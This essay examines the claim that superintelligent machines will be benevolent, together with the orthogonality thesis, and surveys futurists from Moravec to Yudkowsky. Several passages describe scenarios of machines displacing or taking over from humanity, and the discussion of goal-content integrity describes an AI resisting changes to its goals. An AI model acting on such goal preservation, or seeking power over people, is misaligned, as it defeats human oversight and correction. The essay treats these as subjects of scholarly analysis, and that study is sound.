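# The inference from intelligence to benevolence, and the orthogonality thesis as a reply to it

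## The inference from intelligence to benevolence, step by step

The benevolence inference is the step from "this machine is very intelligent" to "this machine will treat people well". It matters most for superintelligence, a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. If the inference is sound, the builders of such a mind can concentrate on making it intelligent, and good conduct will follow. Otherwise, someone has to give it good goals separately, and may get only one chance, because a mind that far outthinks its makers could be impossible to stop.

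In the late 1980s and 1990s, some transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, inferred that a sufficiently intelligent being would be benevolent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now known for warning about artificial intelligence, recalled in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Read the Sequences) that he once thought superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) states the standard reply, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Armstrong defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, partly because the contrary argument, that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally, is "surprisingly common".

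People still make that argument. In *Solace*, Thompson (2025) reviews studies of children with very high IQs, many of whom showed an unusual concern for fairness, and cites the high scores of recent AI models on a test of moral reasoning. Thompson concludes that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be", and that people can therefore stop fearing superintelligence. Getting from gifted children to a superintelligent machine requires much more reasoning, most of which depends on what "smarter" and "kinder" mean.

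### The terms

"Intelligence" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow, instrumental sense, it is what Bostrom calls "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This skill can serve any end, so a poisoner can have as much of it as a physician. The wide sense also includes wisdom, meaning good judgement about which ends are worth having. Bostrom has used this sense too. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom 2003) includes "general wisdom" in its definition of superintelligence, as one of the things at which such a mind would vastly outperform people.

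Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon built an objection on this ambiguity, which the mathematician Häggström (2021) sets out and answers in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They argue that a superintelligence by definition outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest, and that ethics is such a domain, so a superintelligence would understand better than any human that it should not kill everyone to make paperclips. But if the benevolence inference uses this wide sense of "intelligent", it includes wisdom by definition. A machine that plans, invents and persuades far better than people do could overpower them whether or not it was wise, so anyone who wants reassurance about that machine has to show that the skill brings wisdom with it. The inference is therefore only interesting when "intelligent" means good at reaching ends.

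Many people draw the inference even when intelligence is defined only as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent is working towards. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, and in the later studies they told participants to use this definition. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Participants expected a more intelligent agent to have more of both. When a described breakthrough took an AI from very low to superhuman intelligence, the average expected change was 0.92 standard deviations above no change for moral motivation and 1.25 for moral competence. The same participants also expected the AI to become more dangerous.

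An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It may want to mine ore, but only to make wire for paperclips, and it would stop mining as soon as it found a better source of metal.

Benevolence can be either kind of goal. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, distinguishes an agent that values human welfare for itself from one that helps people because it expects something in return. The conclusion of the benevolence inference is about conduct, so both agents satisfy it as long as they treat people well. But the second agent would lose its reason to help people if it stopped expecting anything in return.

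Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many philosophers accept only a conditional form, in which the judgement motivates a person who is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might be neither. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, judgement alone cannot motivate anyone, because beliefs lead to action only when some desire is also present.

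### The four-step chain

With these terms the main argument for the inference comes apart into four steps:

1. A smarter mind knows better what is right.
2. Knowing what is right moves that mind to do it.
3. This motive outweighs whatever else the mind wants.
4. What is right is good for people.

Together, the four steps imply that a sufficiently intelligent machine will treat people well. Some thinkers have combined several of the steps. Socrates, for example, held that virtue is a form of knowledge and that nobody knowingly does wrong, which covers every step except the last. Separating the steps is useful because a person can accept any three and reject the fourth, and the kind of machine to expect depends on which step is rejected.

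Greater intelligence might not bring moral knowledge, because there may be no moral facts to know. Häggström points out that intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as reach true ones, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine will reason its way to "killing people is wrong" only if that sentence is true in some sense that does not depend on the machine's own goals, which is why the argument needs moral realism. Even realism may not be enough. Bostrom allows that there could be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack a faculty needed to grasp them.

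If knowledge does not supply a motive, a machine can know what it ought to do and not care. Philosophers call a human being like this an amoralist. Dung describes amoralists who could write excellent ethics papers or give others sound ethical advice and remain unmoved by it. He argues that internalism, which seems to rule out amoralists, rules out very little. If a machine called killing wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement, but that conclusion would not have prevented the deaths.

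A machine could also have a moral motive too weak to determine what it does. Internalism implies only that a moral judgement provides some motivation. A person who finds a wallet can want to return it and still keep the money, and a paperclip maximizer with a weak moral motive would likewise feel something like regret but still make paperclips. Bostrom makes the same point about machines, arguing that even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent with other desires of "sufficient, overriding strength" may still pursue any course of action.

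The last step is the easiest to overlook, since people usually assume that what is morally right is also good for them. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) raises the possibility that superintelligences in search of the deepest truths about the universe might find a purpose, or even a God, to whom humans are irrelevant. Machines that people had designed to be friendly might then set humanity aside for something higher, and people would fare badly even though the machines knew what was right and acted on it.

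The argument works only if every step holds, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 41 percent chance. The chance that the machine turns out kind could be higher, because it might treat people well for reasons unrelated to moral knowledge.

### Three routes around the chain

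One such reason is reflection. A machine able to think about anything can think about its own final goals, and it might discard some of them as pointless or confused, much as people give up ambitions they have outgrown. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that plays Go, and is clever enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, would never wonder whether winning at Go is worth it. The machine would not first have to discover an objective moral truth, but it would have to give up goals it currently has, and it has a reason not to, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity: an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future self still has them. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the machine would still have to reason about its ends, because hardly any goal worth giving it is simple enough to program in full. If the goal is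 to make paperclips, for example, do staples count, or clips too small to hold paper? The machine would have to work out for itself what its goal is, and doing so is already a form of reasoning about ends.

Kindness might also serve the machine's own goals. People keep promises partly because they want others to deal with them again, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could have the same reason to trade honestly with its suppliers. Peter Diamandis, in Metatrends' *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*, calls cooperation "the Nash equilibrium of high intelligence". A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. On this argument, a machine could treat people well without moral knowledge or a change of goals, as long as it benefited from doing so. According to the LessWrong entry, that benefit depends on rough equality of power,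 since people could do little to punish or reward a machine far stronger than they are.

A machine could instead behave well because of its human origins. Bostrom accepts one form of this idea, in which a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit that person's motives and keep some of them after its owners had made it superintelligent, although the copying or the enhancement could also corrupt them. Metatrends applies the idea to present systems, which companies grow "from human language, human stories, and human feedback". On this account, the machine's intelligence and kindness both come from humans, and neither produces the other, so raising its intelligence by other means would give no reason to expect more kindness. A machine that learns from human writing also learns from the cruelty recorded in it.

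### How strong the claim is

The claim that smarter machines will be kinder has several versions. The strongest is that every possible superintelligence is benevolent, however it is built. Morari (2026) comes close to this in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, calling the paperclip maximizer "a logical contradiction". Petersen describes an older, Kantian argument for the same conclusion: if seeking a consistent policy for action is enough to make an agent ethical, and intelligence requires consistency, then any superintelligence must be ethical.

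A more cautious person may hold only that all minds above some level of intelligence are good. Diamandis writes similarly that if reason can discover moral truths, "sufficient intelligence" tends towards them as it does towards correct mathematics. How reassuring this is depends on where the threshold lies. A machine may need much less intelligence to overpower humanity than to see why it should not. Machines between those two levels would be dangerous and not yet good.

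The claim may instead be that wicked superintelligences are possible, but the ones people build will probably turn out well by default. Dung finds a version of this in the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that responding properly to evidence and responding properly to ethical considerations may have a common basis, so that an engineer could not easily remove the second without damaging the first. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what is possible, but if true it would remove much of the reason for alarm.

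The weakest claim is that a superintelligence will be good if its builders make it in a certain way. On this view, its goodness depends very little on its intelligence. Bostrom could accept this claim without changing his other views, since he wrote in 2003 that it would be "up to the designers" to specify a superintelligence's original motivations.

Writers often shift between these claims. Diamandis begins with moral truths that a clever enough mind would find. He then grants that the orthogonality thesis "may be true in principle but not in practice", which is a claim about likelihood. Finally, he concedes that Anthropic's Claude models "didn't become safe by scaling alone" and needed deliberate training. That concession supports a claim about how AI is built, and if anything it counts against the idea that intelligence by itself leads to goodness.

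The familiar objection to all of these claims is that a person can be both brilliant and cruel. Ted Kaczynski, for example, was a gifted mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. Armstrong lists him among the scientists whose conduct suggests that ethics and intelligence vary independently. Thompson puts Kaczynski's IQ at 167 but treats him as a rare exception, and blames a traumatic week he spent isolated in hospital as a baby. His case is stronger evidence against some of the claims than against others.

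An intelligent but cruel human refutes the idea that intelligence as such, at any level, includes goodness. He does not strictly refute the claim that every superintelligence must be good, because he is not one. Refuting that claim requires a cruel superintelligence, though an imaginary one is enough if its description contains no contradiction. Petersen mentions one candidate, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants to maximize the suffering in the world.

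Kaczynski is no use against a threshold version of the claim, since a defender can reply that he fell short of the threshold. But if he was not intelligent enough to count, then neither were Thompson's gifted children, so the reply rules out the human evidence for the claim as well as the evidence against it.

A claim about what happens by default is a claim about rates, so it can survive a fair number of exceptions. Thompson's answer is reasonable up to this point. But if a bad week in infancy could undo the effect of an IQ of 167, then goodness depends on a mind's history as well as its intelligence, and the default holds only for minds with the right sort of history. That is close to the claim about construction. Only a machine that people had built in the recommended way and that still turned out cruel would count against that claim, so Kaczynski's case does not.

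## Futurists who expected benevolent machines, 1988 to 2005

Between 1988 and 2005, several roboticists, programmers and philosophers wrote hopefully about machines far more intelligent than people. Some expected the machines to be kind to people. Others expected them to be humanity's worthy heirs, so admirable that people should be content to leave the world to them. Someone can hold the second view while expecting no human being to survive, so these writers' hope does not show that they inferred benevolence from intelligence.

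### Tame servants and wild heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human culture would eventually pass to machines able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Culture could then evolve "independently of human biology and its limitations". In *Robot* (1999), he explained that he thought of these machines as children because they "will grow from us, learn our skills, and share our goals and values", a line quoted by the bookseller Blackwell's. Moravec therefore expected the machines to get good values from their human origins, which is one of the ways to expect benevolence without relying on the four-step argument.

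Moravec accepted that robots might outlive humanity, as children usually outlive their parents. In his synopsis of *Robot* (Moravec, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*), he conceded that they could quickly "displace us from existence". This alarmed him less than it did many people, because he saw the robots as "ourselves in more potent form", and he thought humans should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In the meantime, people could create "tame" superintelligences to support them in comfort, as some grown children support elderly parents. But he expected the future to belong to the "wild" ones, which no human would control.

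Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, had already explained how the taming would work. Fully automated companies would run the economy, and human voters would tax them to fund a pension that eventually began at birth. Each company would have immensely powerful software for reasoning and planning, and a much simpler module that determined which outcomes it found desirable. People would program that module with a detailed version of the Three Laws of Robotics, the rules in Isaac Asimov's stories that stop robots from harming people. Companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat". Intelligence and desire are separate parts of the machine in this design, which is close to what Bostrom would argue nineteen years later.

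Moravec did not think the design was foolproof. Accident or malice could still produce a rogue "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals", so he wanted law-abiding companies to have built-in instructions to suppress outlaws. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, the science-fiction writer Charles Platt objected that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that everything would depend on how people created it.

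Moravec also told Platt that household robots would love their owners, but he meant something fairly modest by love. He had explained to another interviewer, Dike Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that a robot designed to serve someone would estimate what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to make the owner happier. Anyone watching would say it was acting lovingly, and the robot could say the same of itself. A more intelligent robot would please its owner better, but its wish to please would come from its designers.

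Moravec needed a different argument for wild machines. In 1993 he called freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth". People who wanted to become superintelligent would have to give up their legal standing as humans, take a severance payment and leave the planet. In space, they would live alongside former companies, and Moravec called both "Exes". He expected the former humans to remain decent, partly because decency would benefit them. A person can keep up relationships with about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember how billions had behaved, so a cheat would struggle to find partners.

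Under this argument, cooperation protects only those who have something to offer. Moravec wrote that an Ex that fell behind its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and that the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before becoming Exes. Two years later he told Platt that machines from space would eventually want the Earth for their own purposes. He said humanity would not last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He thought the machines might later recreate people in simulations, out of interest in their own history.

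Moravec could be harsher still. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) recounts a 1993 exchange in which Moravec told the writer Mark Dery that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate, but the remark fits the rest of Moravec's work. Moravec expected machines to be kind to people for as long as people built them to be, and to be worthy heirs after that. He did not claim that greater intelligence would make a machine kinder.

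### Benevolence among the extropians

Many of Moravec's admirers were extropians, members of a transhumanist movement that the philosopher Max More helped start. Goertzel dates the movement's magazine to 1988, when the first issue had a print run of fifty copies, and its email list to 1991. The movement held its first conference in 1994, and More edited the proceedings, which included Moravec's *The Age of Robots*.

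In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) set out seven values: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. None is a prediction about how superintelligent machines will treat people. More wrote that the document deliberately left out particular beliefs and conclusions. He did predict that people would "co-evolve with the products of our minds" and finally build intelligent technology into themselves. If that happened, the superintelligences would be former humans, and they would decide how to treat people who had declined the technology.

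More gave some grounds for optimism about that. He thought people could use self-awareness and respect for others to rise above the urges towards hostility and domination that evolution had left them with. Goertzel quotes another essay, in which More compared the ideal extropian to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, the superior human being of the future, and said this person "will exude benevolence, emanating its excess of health and self-confidence". This resembles the benevolence inference, but More was describing an improved human whose benevolence comes from health and confidence. A machine could be extremely intelligent without anything corresponding to either.

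Another of More's principles counts against trusting a superintelligence to be good. He distinguished practical optimism, which leads people to act, from passive faith that some outside force, such as God, the state or extraterrestrials, will solve their problems. Anyone who stopped worrying about superintelligence because they were sure it would be benevolent would be showing passive faith. More (2003) kept the distinction in a later revision, *Principles of Extropy*.

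Goertzel also reported that extropians regarded morals as relative to biology and culture. This view is hard to reconcile with the first step of the main argument, which depends on moral realism. But opinion in the movement varied. On the email list in January 1999, Yudkowsky wrote of an objective morality that "motivates superintelligences" (*Socialism, Intelligence, and Posthumanity*). This idea combines the first two steps.

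### Machines like us, and machines unlike us

The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a much larger audience with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). J. Storrs Hall writes in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that Kurzweil worried less than researchers who feared that a self-improving AI might delete whatever conscience its makers had given it. Hall attributes this to Kurzweil's expectation that AI would grow out of neuroscience and so be "essentially human in character". Goertzel (2004) similarly wrote in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* that Kurzweil sometimes seemed to picture the future as much like the present, but with AI minds to talk to and without death, disease or poverty. On these accounts, Kurzweil based his optimism on AI's human origins, as Moravec had, rather than on its intelligence.

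Hall also mentions that Steven Pinker, Yudkowsky and Jeff Hawkins had suggested that AI systems would lack the baser human instincts and would therefore need no moral restraints. This is the opposite of expecting machines to be safe because they would be like humans. The two ideas are compatible if a machine has human sympathy without human aggression, but then somebody has to choose which traits to copy. Hall doubted that those people would choose well. He expected companies to build AI systems that were "aggressive, opportunistic, and selfish", and armed forces to build ones with different but equally disturbing motives.

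### Getting better by getting smarter

Hall came closer to the benevolence inference than Moravec, More or Kurzweil. He first wrote on the subject in "Ethics for Machines" in 2000, and Peter Voss, another writer on AI, replied with "Ethics for Transhumans". The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, published Voss's summary of the reply. Voss complained that Hall never properly defined or justified the goal his ethics implied, which Voss called "group dynamism". He also said that Hall rejected a "rationally derived morality" and overlooked how much morality depends on high-level intelligence and consciousness.

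Voss's complaints support the first step of the main argument. If reason can work out what is right, a better reasoner should be able to work it out better. The complaints do not establish the second step, from knowing what is right to wanting to do it.

*The Age of Virtuous Machines* came a few years later and falls just outside the period, since it cites a World Bank report from 2006, but it gives the fullest case for expecting virtue from intelligence. Hall argues mainly from history that over the last forty thousand years people have gone from small tribes in almost constant war to largely peaceful societies that span continents. Their genes have hardly changed in that time, so he credits their ideas: "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter". He considers ethics and science "the same thing" in a surprisingly strong sense, since both are collections of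 lessons gathered over many generations. An AI that could read and understand all of moral philosophy, history and economics would know those lessons better than any human.

Hall argues that self-interest provides a motive for acting on the lessons. Lying and stealing benefit people only in the very short term, he writes, and smarter people are more likely to see this and act accordingly. He points out that criminals tend to have lower IQs and that lawless countries tend to be poor. In the World Bank's figures, total wealth per person was $439,063 in high-income countries and $7,532 in low-income ones. Of the high-income total, $353,339 was intangible, mostly people's skills and the value of their institutions. These figures suggest that honesty is good for a society, but they don't show that it is best for each member, since one powerful enough to ignore the law might do better by stealing.

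Hall's argument for trade between unequal partners uses the economic law of comparative advantage. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, and you trade him twelve widgets for all eight. You finish with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys, which would have taken you eight and a half hours to make alone, so you save half an hour even though you are faster than Joe at making both. Joe gets twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours to make.

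Hall concludes that trading with people will remain in the machines' interest, however productive the machines become. The example shows that trading with Joe is better than ignoring him, but not whether you would gain more by taking his workshop and using it yourself, which is the choice a superintelligence might face.

Hall gives other reasons for hope. An AI that expects to live forever has a long time in which its crimes might be discovered. It could also start out nice and learn selfishness only if it had to, whereas he thinks human babies start out selfish and have to learn to be nice. To keep an AI good through repeated self-improvement, he would start it with traits it would have no reason to remove, such as knowledge of economics and the ability to prove itself trustworthy. He includes self-interest because a community can reward and punish a creature that cares about its own fate.

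But Hall did not think intelligence was enough. He called an AI without a conscience "a superhuman psychopath" and thought it almost certain that someone would build one, probably within two decades. By a conscience he meant both inborn moral machinery and an ethic inherited from a culture, and an engineer could leave out either. He also warned that if some AI systems became far more powerful than others, they might have less reason to return favours. He predicted that AI systems, if people built them wisely, would "stand a very good chance" of being morally better than people.

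Hall was also unusually candid about the last step, the claim that what is right is good for people. If machines became more honest and more caring than humans, he wrote, they "might refuse to deal with us, and we would deserve it". He hoped the machines would instead teach people to be better, but he thought people would have to work hard to earn their company.

### Compassion as an attractor

In a 2004 essay, Goertzel argued that reason can test whether a rule serves some principle, and can test that principle against a deeper one, but eventually somebody has to choose a premise without a reason. On this view, a superintelligence could not work out the right values from logic alone, so the usual first step in the argument from intelligence to benevolence fails.

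Goertzel thought some values might spread anyway, because they are attractors. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. He called a pattern a universal attractor if it tends to arise in many kinds of complex system, and he proposed that moderate compassion is one. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, so each benefits from being kind to the others, even those who are not relatives. This reasoning does not support unlimited compassion, and Goertzel did not expect it to.

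He found it harder to explain how compassion could evolve in a society as large as modern America, where people gain less directly from being kind. He answered that a society without compassion would collapse into tribes, and compassion would then evolve again. Even if that is true, the argument applies only to minds that need one another, and a superintelligence might not need anyone.

Goertzel wanted AI systems to maximize happiness, growth and choice, a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of the patterns in the universe. He included choice because happiness and growth alone would permit an AI to kill unhappy or unproductive minds painlessly and replace them with better ones. But when two beings want incompatible things, the principle favours the one whose choice would lead to more happiness and growth, and in a dispute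 between a human and a superintelligence that would often be the superintelligence.

He did not consider "be nice to humans" a safer instruction. He expected such a specific rule to disappear as a self-improving AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and thought an abstract principle had a better chance of surviving. This was an intuition, and he wanted to test it on simple self-modifying programs.

Goertzel was less worried that a superintelligence would try to seize all the computing power in the universe. He blamed this fear on "rampant anthropomorphism" and thought an AI would probably lust for power only if a programmer deliberately made it do so. Hall, who was otherwise at least as hopeful, gave a reason to doubt this. When two agents with different goals could both use the same resource, each does better by controlling it, so almost any goal gives an agent some reason to want power.

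Goertzel was closer to Moravec on the fate of humanity. He cared more about a legacy of voluntary joyous growth than about whether the human race continued for millions of years. He even described the beauty of a species choosing to end itself gracefully, though he admitted he was being deliberately outrageous and said he would never act against his own species. In practice, he proposed experimenting with simpler AI first. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, he thought people should build a limited "AI Big Brother" to stop anyone from creating it. Otherwise, they should build self-modifying AI quickly, teach it good principles and "hope for the best".

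### Vinge and Joy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the idea of the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and the future becomes hard to predict. Blair quotes him as saying that the world would then "pass beyond our understanding". In his 1993 essay on the subject, Vinge warned that soon after the creation of superhuman intelligence "the human era will be ended", a line that Hall uses as an epigraph. Vinge does not say in either statement whether the new minds will be kind.

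In September 1998, members of the Extropians email list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea of the Singularity, and Vinge joined in. He reduced it to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was plausible after a few more years of technical progress and that the advances that followed would be harder to understand than those of the past. Beyond that, he wrote, the form of the post-human world was "not at all specified or restricted". Asked to bet, he ranked a very sudden takeoff as most likely and no Singularity second. He thought one of his less likely scenarios would probably be "gentle", but he was describing its speed.

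Vinge's position undermines confident predictions of every kind about superhuman minds. If people cannot understand such minds, they cannot infer whether those minds will be benevolent or hostile. Hal Finney thought this went too far. He pointed out that insects understand almost nothing about humans, but a butterfly that avoids large animals is right to avoid people. He thought humans might likewise predict a few simple things about vastly superior minds. His example is not very reassuring, since the butterfly is right to treat humans as a threat.

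Other contributors also had doubts. The economist Robin Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast changes but few agreed on what would change or why. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already did things no single mind could grasp, and still made stupid mistakes. He saw no reason to think that minds with direct neural links would be perfectly sane and rational.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised a different worry in his 2000 essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Goertzel cites him as wanting people to renounce dangerous technologies. In remarks that the Foresight Institute reprinted, Joy said nation-states had long been able to destroy civilization, but giving such power to individuals was "really an unprecedented situation".

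The benevolence inference does little to answer Joy. A self-replicating machine need not be intelligent to be dangerous, and a murderer could use such a powerful weapon before a benevolent superintelligence existed to prevent it. Goertzel agreed with Joy about much of the danger but rejected his remedy of giving up the technologies. He thought most people would keep technologies that benefited them, and that the few who gave them up would not change what everyone else did. He preferred to put AI systems that were less destructive than humans in charge of the most dangerous inventions. That arrangement makes it especially important for the AI systems to be good.

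### Why the expectation was attractive

The extropians had great faith in reason and progress. More described a long ascent from the first self-replicating molecules to the human brain, with each stage more intelligent than the last, and he thought social and moral practices were still improving. Hall gave a similar history and drew a lesson about machines from it. Someone who believes that reason has already made people less violent will naturally expect more reason to continue the trend. But the people in that history had human feelings for reason to work on, and a machine might have none.

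Critics of technology also had a poor record. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked in 1923 that people had greeted every great invention, from fire to flying, as an insult to some god. Goertzel observed that humanity eventually embraces nearly all technologies, often after initial scepticism. When an advertisement in the *New York Times* criticised techno-utopianism, the Foresight Institute's news page linked to a reply titled "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again". This record is a good reason to discount vague alarm about new tools, but it is a weaker guide to superintelligence, which, unlike an aeroplane, could have goals of its own.

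Science fiction had accustomed many of these writers to the idea of wise machines. As a boy, Moravec repeatedly read *The World of Null-A*, a novel in which a giant computer oversees the contests that decide people's place in society. He told Blair that he "really identified with it" and had been disappointed to realise that he was not a robot. Hall begins his chapter with a passage from Asimov in which a character calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are". Science fiction also contained warnings, such as Jack Williamson's *The Humanoids*, which Goertzel discusses. Its robots care so much about human happiness that they give no weight to what people want.

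Distrust of imposed control may have mattered as much as any of these. Extropians opposed any authority that people had not chosen, and More wrote that no group of experts could understand and control the endless complexity of a society. Some had personal reasons, such as Goertzel's friend Sasha Chislenko, who had escaped illegally from the Soviet Union and regarded government as almost entirely evil. People with these convictions could easily see writing permanent rules into a new mind as tyranny, and would welcome the idea that the mind could become good on its own. Goertzel admitted that his AI Big Brother might be the best option, but he disliked it because it conflicted with his values of growth, choice and happiness.

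Not everyone who shared this distrust wanted machines to be free. Moravec told Blair he had "free-market reflexes", but he wanted to keep Earth's superintelligent machines in "disenfranchised bondage" and build them to enjoy it.

### How common the assumption was

Few of the writers who published at length directly inferred benevolence from intelligence. Hall argued that greater intelligence tends to bring better conduct, but even he thought a machine would also need a conscience. Voss defended the first of these claims. Yudkowsky went further than either in his posts to the email list. Moravec and Kurzweil argued from machines' human origins, More made no prediction about machines' morals in his seven principles, and Goertzel denied that reason could choose values at all. Vinge and Joy did not promise that machines would be benevolent.

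It is harder to know what ordinary members of the extropians list believed. The list was very active, but the best-known record of the 1998 discussion contains only fifteen selected posts. The contributors mostly argued about how fast the Singularity would come and whether anyone could predict what would follow. Many subscribers may have assumed that superintelligence would be benevolent without writing down a reason.

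By the end of the period, probably only a minority of people who studied the subject held the assumption. Hall, who had reason to welcome allies, wrote that it was "common (although not universal)" for such people to worry about self-improving AI. His one example of someone less worried was Kurzweil, who expected the machines to be essentially human.

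## Yudkowsky's early case for building a superintelligence with no chosen goal

Between 1996 and 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should build a superintelligence as fast as they could, without choosing its final goal. He was seventeen when he began making this case on the Extropians email list. He expected the machine to work out what was worth doing and then do it. Hall thought a machine would need a conscience as well as intelligence, but Yudkowsky expected reasoning to be enough.

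In 2008, Yudkowsky criticized the argument in detail in a series of autobiographical essays. These are clearer than his early writings, but he wrote them from memory because, as he explained in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Read the Sequences), rereading his early work would be "too much pain". His messages and essays from the 1990s are better evidence of what he believed then, and they show that he sometimes noticed problems he later remembered missing.

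### Ethics as a product of intelligence

In December 1996, another member of the list said that superintelligence might not bring sophisticated values with it, and cited human experience as evidence. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human* that nobody should be able to read that sentence "without sensing a possible flaw". He did not name the flaw, but later explained why he had been so sure there was one.

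When Yudkowsky questioned his parents' religion as a child, they told him that experience mattered more than intelligence. He recalled on Read the Sequences that he came to think people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When someone told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were making the same mistake. He believed that people need intelligence to understand themselves, and he had used his own to construct his code of ethics. He thought anyone who doubted the connection should try explaining the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In this puzzle, two people would both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to betray the other.) He reasoned that if some intelligence made ethics possible, far more intelligence would produce far better ethics.

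The chimpanzee is good evidence that ethical reasoning requires intelligence, but chess requires intelligence too, and many brilliant people have no interest in it. Yudkowsky's own childhood also counts against his conclusion. He later realised that his parents had been more intelligent than he was at eleven, but had "used their intelligence only to defeat itself" when defending their religion. If clever people can use their intelligence to protect a false belief, greater intelligence does not guarantee that someone will even know what is right.

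Other beliefs made him want to hurry. At nine, he had read *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to people who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. According to *Raised in Technophilia* (Read the Sequences), he grew up suspicious of anyone who warned that technology had risks as well as benefits. Then, in 1997 or 1998, he noticed that molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, could kill everyone. He still planned to build AI quickly, but his new reason was that AI had to come before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that one person with nanotechnology could either bring about the Singularity or destroy the world, and that delay would only give someone more time to destroy it.

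### The Interim Meaning of Life

Yudkowsky discovered the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names*. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post, he wrote that one sentence in the book had immediately settled what he would do with his life. Within months of reading it, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced the essay to the list in November 1996 and said it included the "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. A commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no version of the essay older than 2000, so Yudkowsky's messages from that winter are the best guide to what he meant.

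He explained the idea two weeks later, in *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996). People usually want one thing for the sake of another. Someone crosses the room to get a tissue, gets the tissue to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop it itching. The chain ends there because evolution made itching unpleasant, without any justification. Yudkowsky defined the meaning of life as a goal that justifies itself and depends on no other goal. He compared it to the First Cause, the uncaused event that some philosophers think must have started every chain of causes.

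Yudkowsky inferred that a goal needing no further justification would be the same for everyone, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would be true of every mind. This conclusion does not follow from his definition, because two minds could each have a different goal that needed no further justification.

Yudkowsky believed that a "Power", Vinge's word for a superintelligent being, would automatically question all its goals. This would lead it to the idea of a meaning of life, and if it could not identify that meaning at once, it would try to find it. As long as this search could override any goals the Power started with, he wrote, "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

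His promise of safety also depended on his belief that human lives have objective meaning. If they had none, he wrote in the same message, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He had withdrawn the promise by the time of *Singularity Analysis* (1998). There he admitted that he had called the Powers ethical without "the faintest idea" what the word meant, and that the ultimate good might require turning all of humanity into raw material. He wrote that people's survival would depend on whether superintelligences needed atoms and whether they considered humans valuable. He knew of excellent arguments on both sides of each question, and said that the arguments changed every month.

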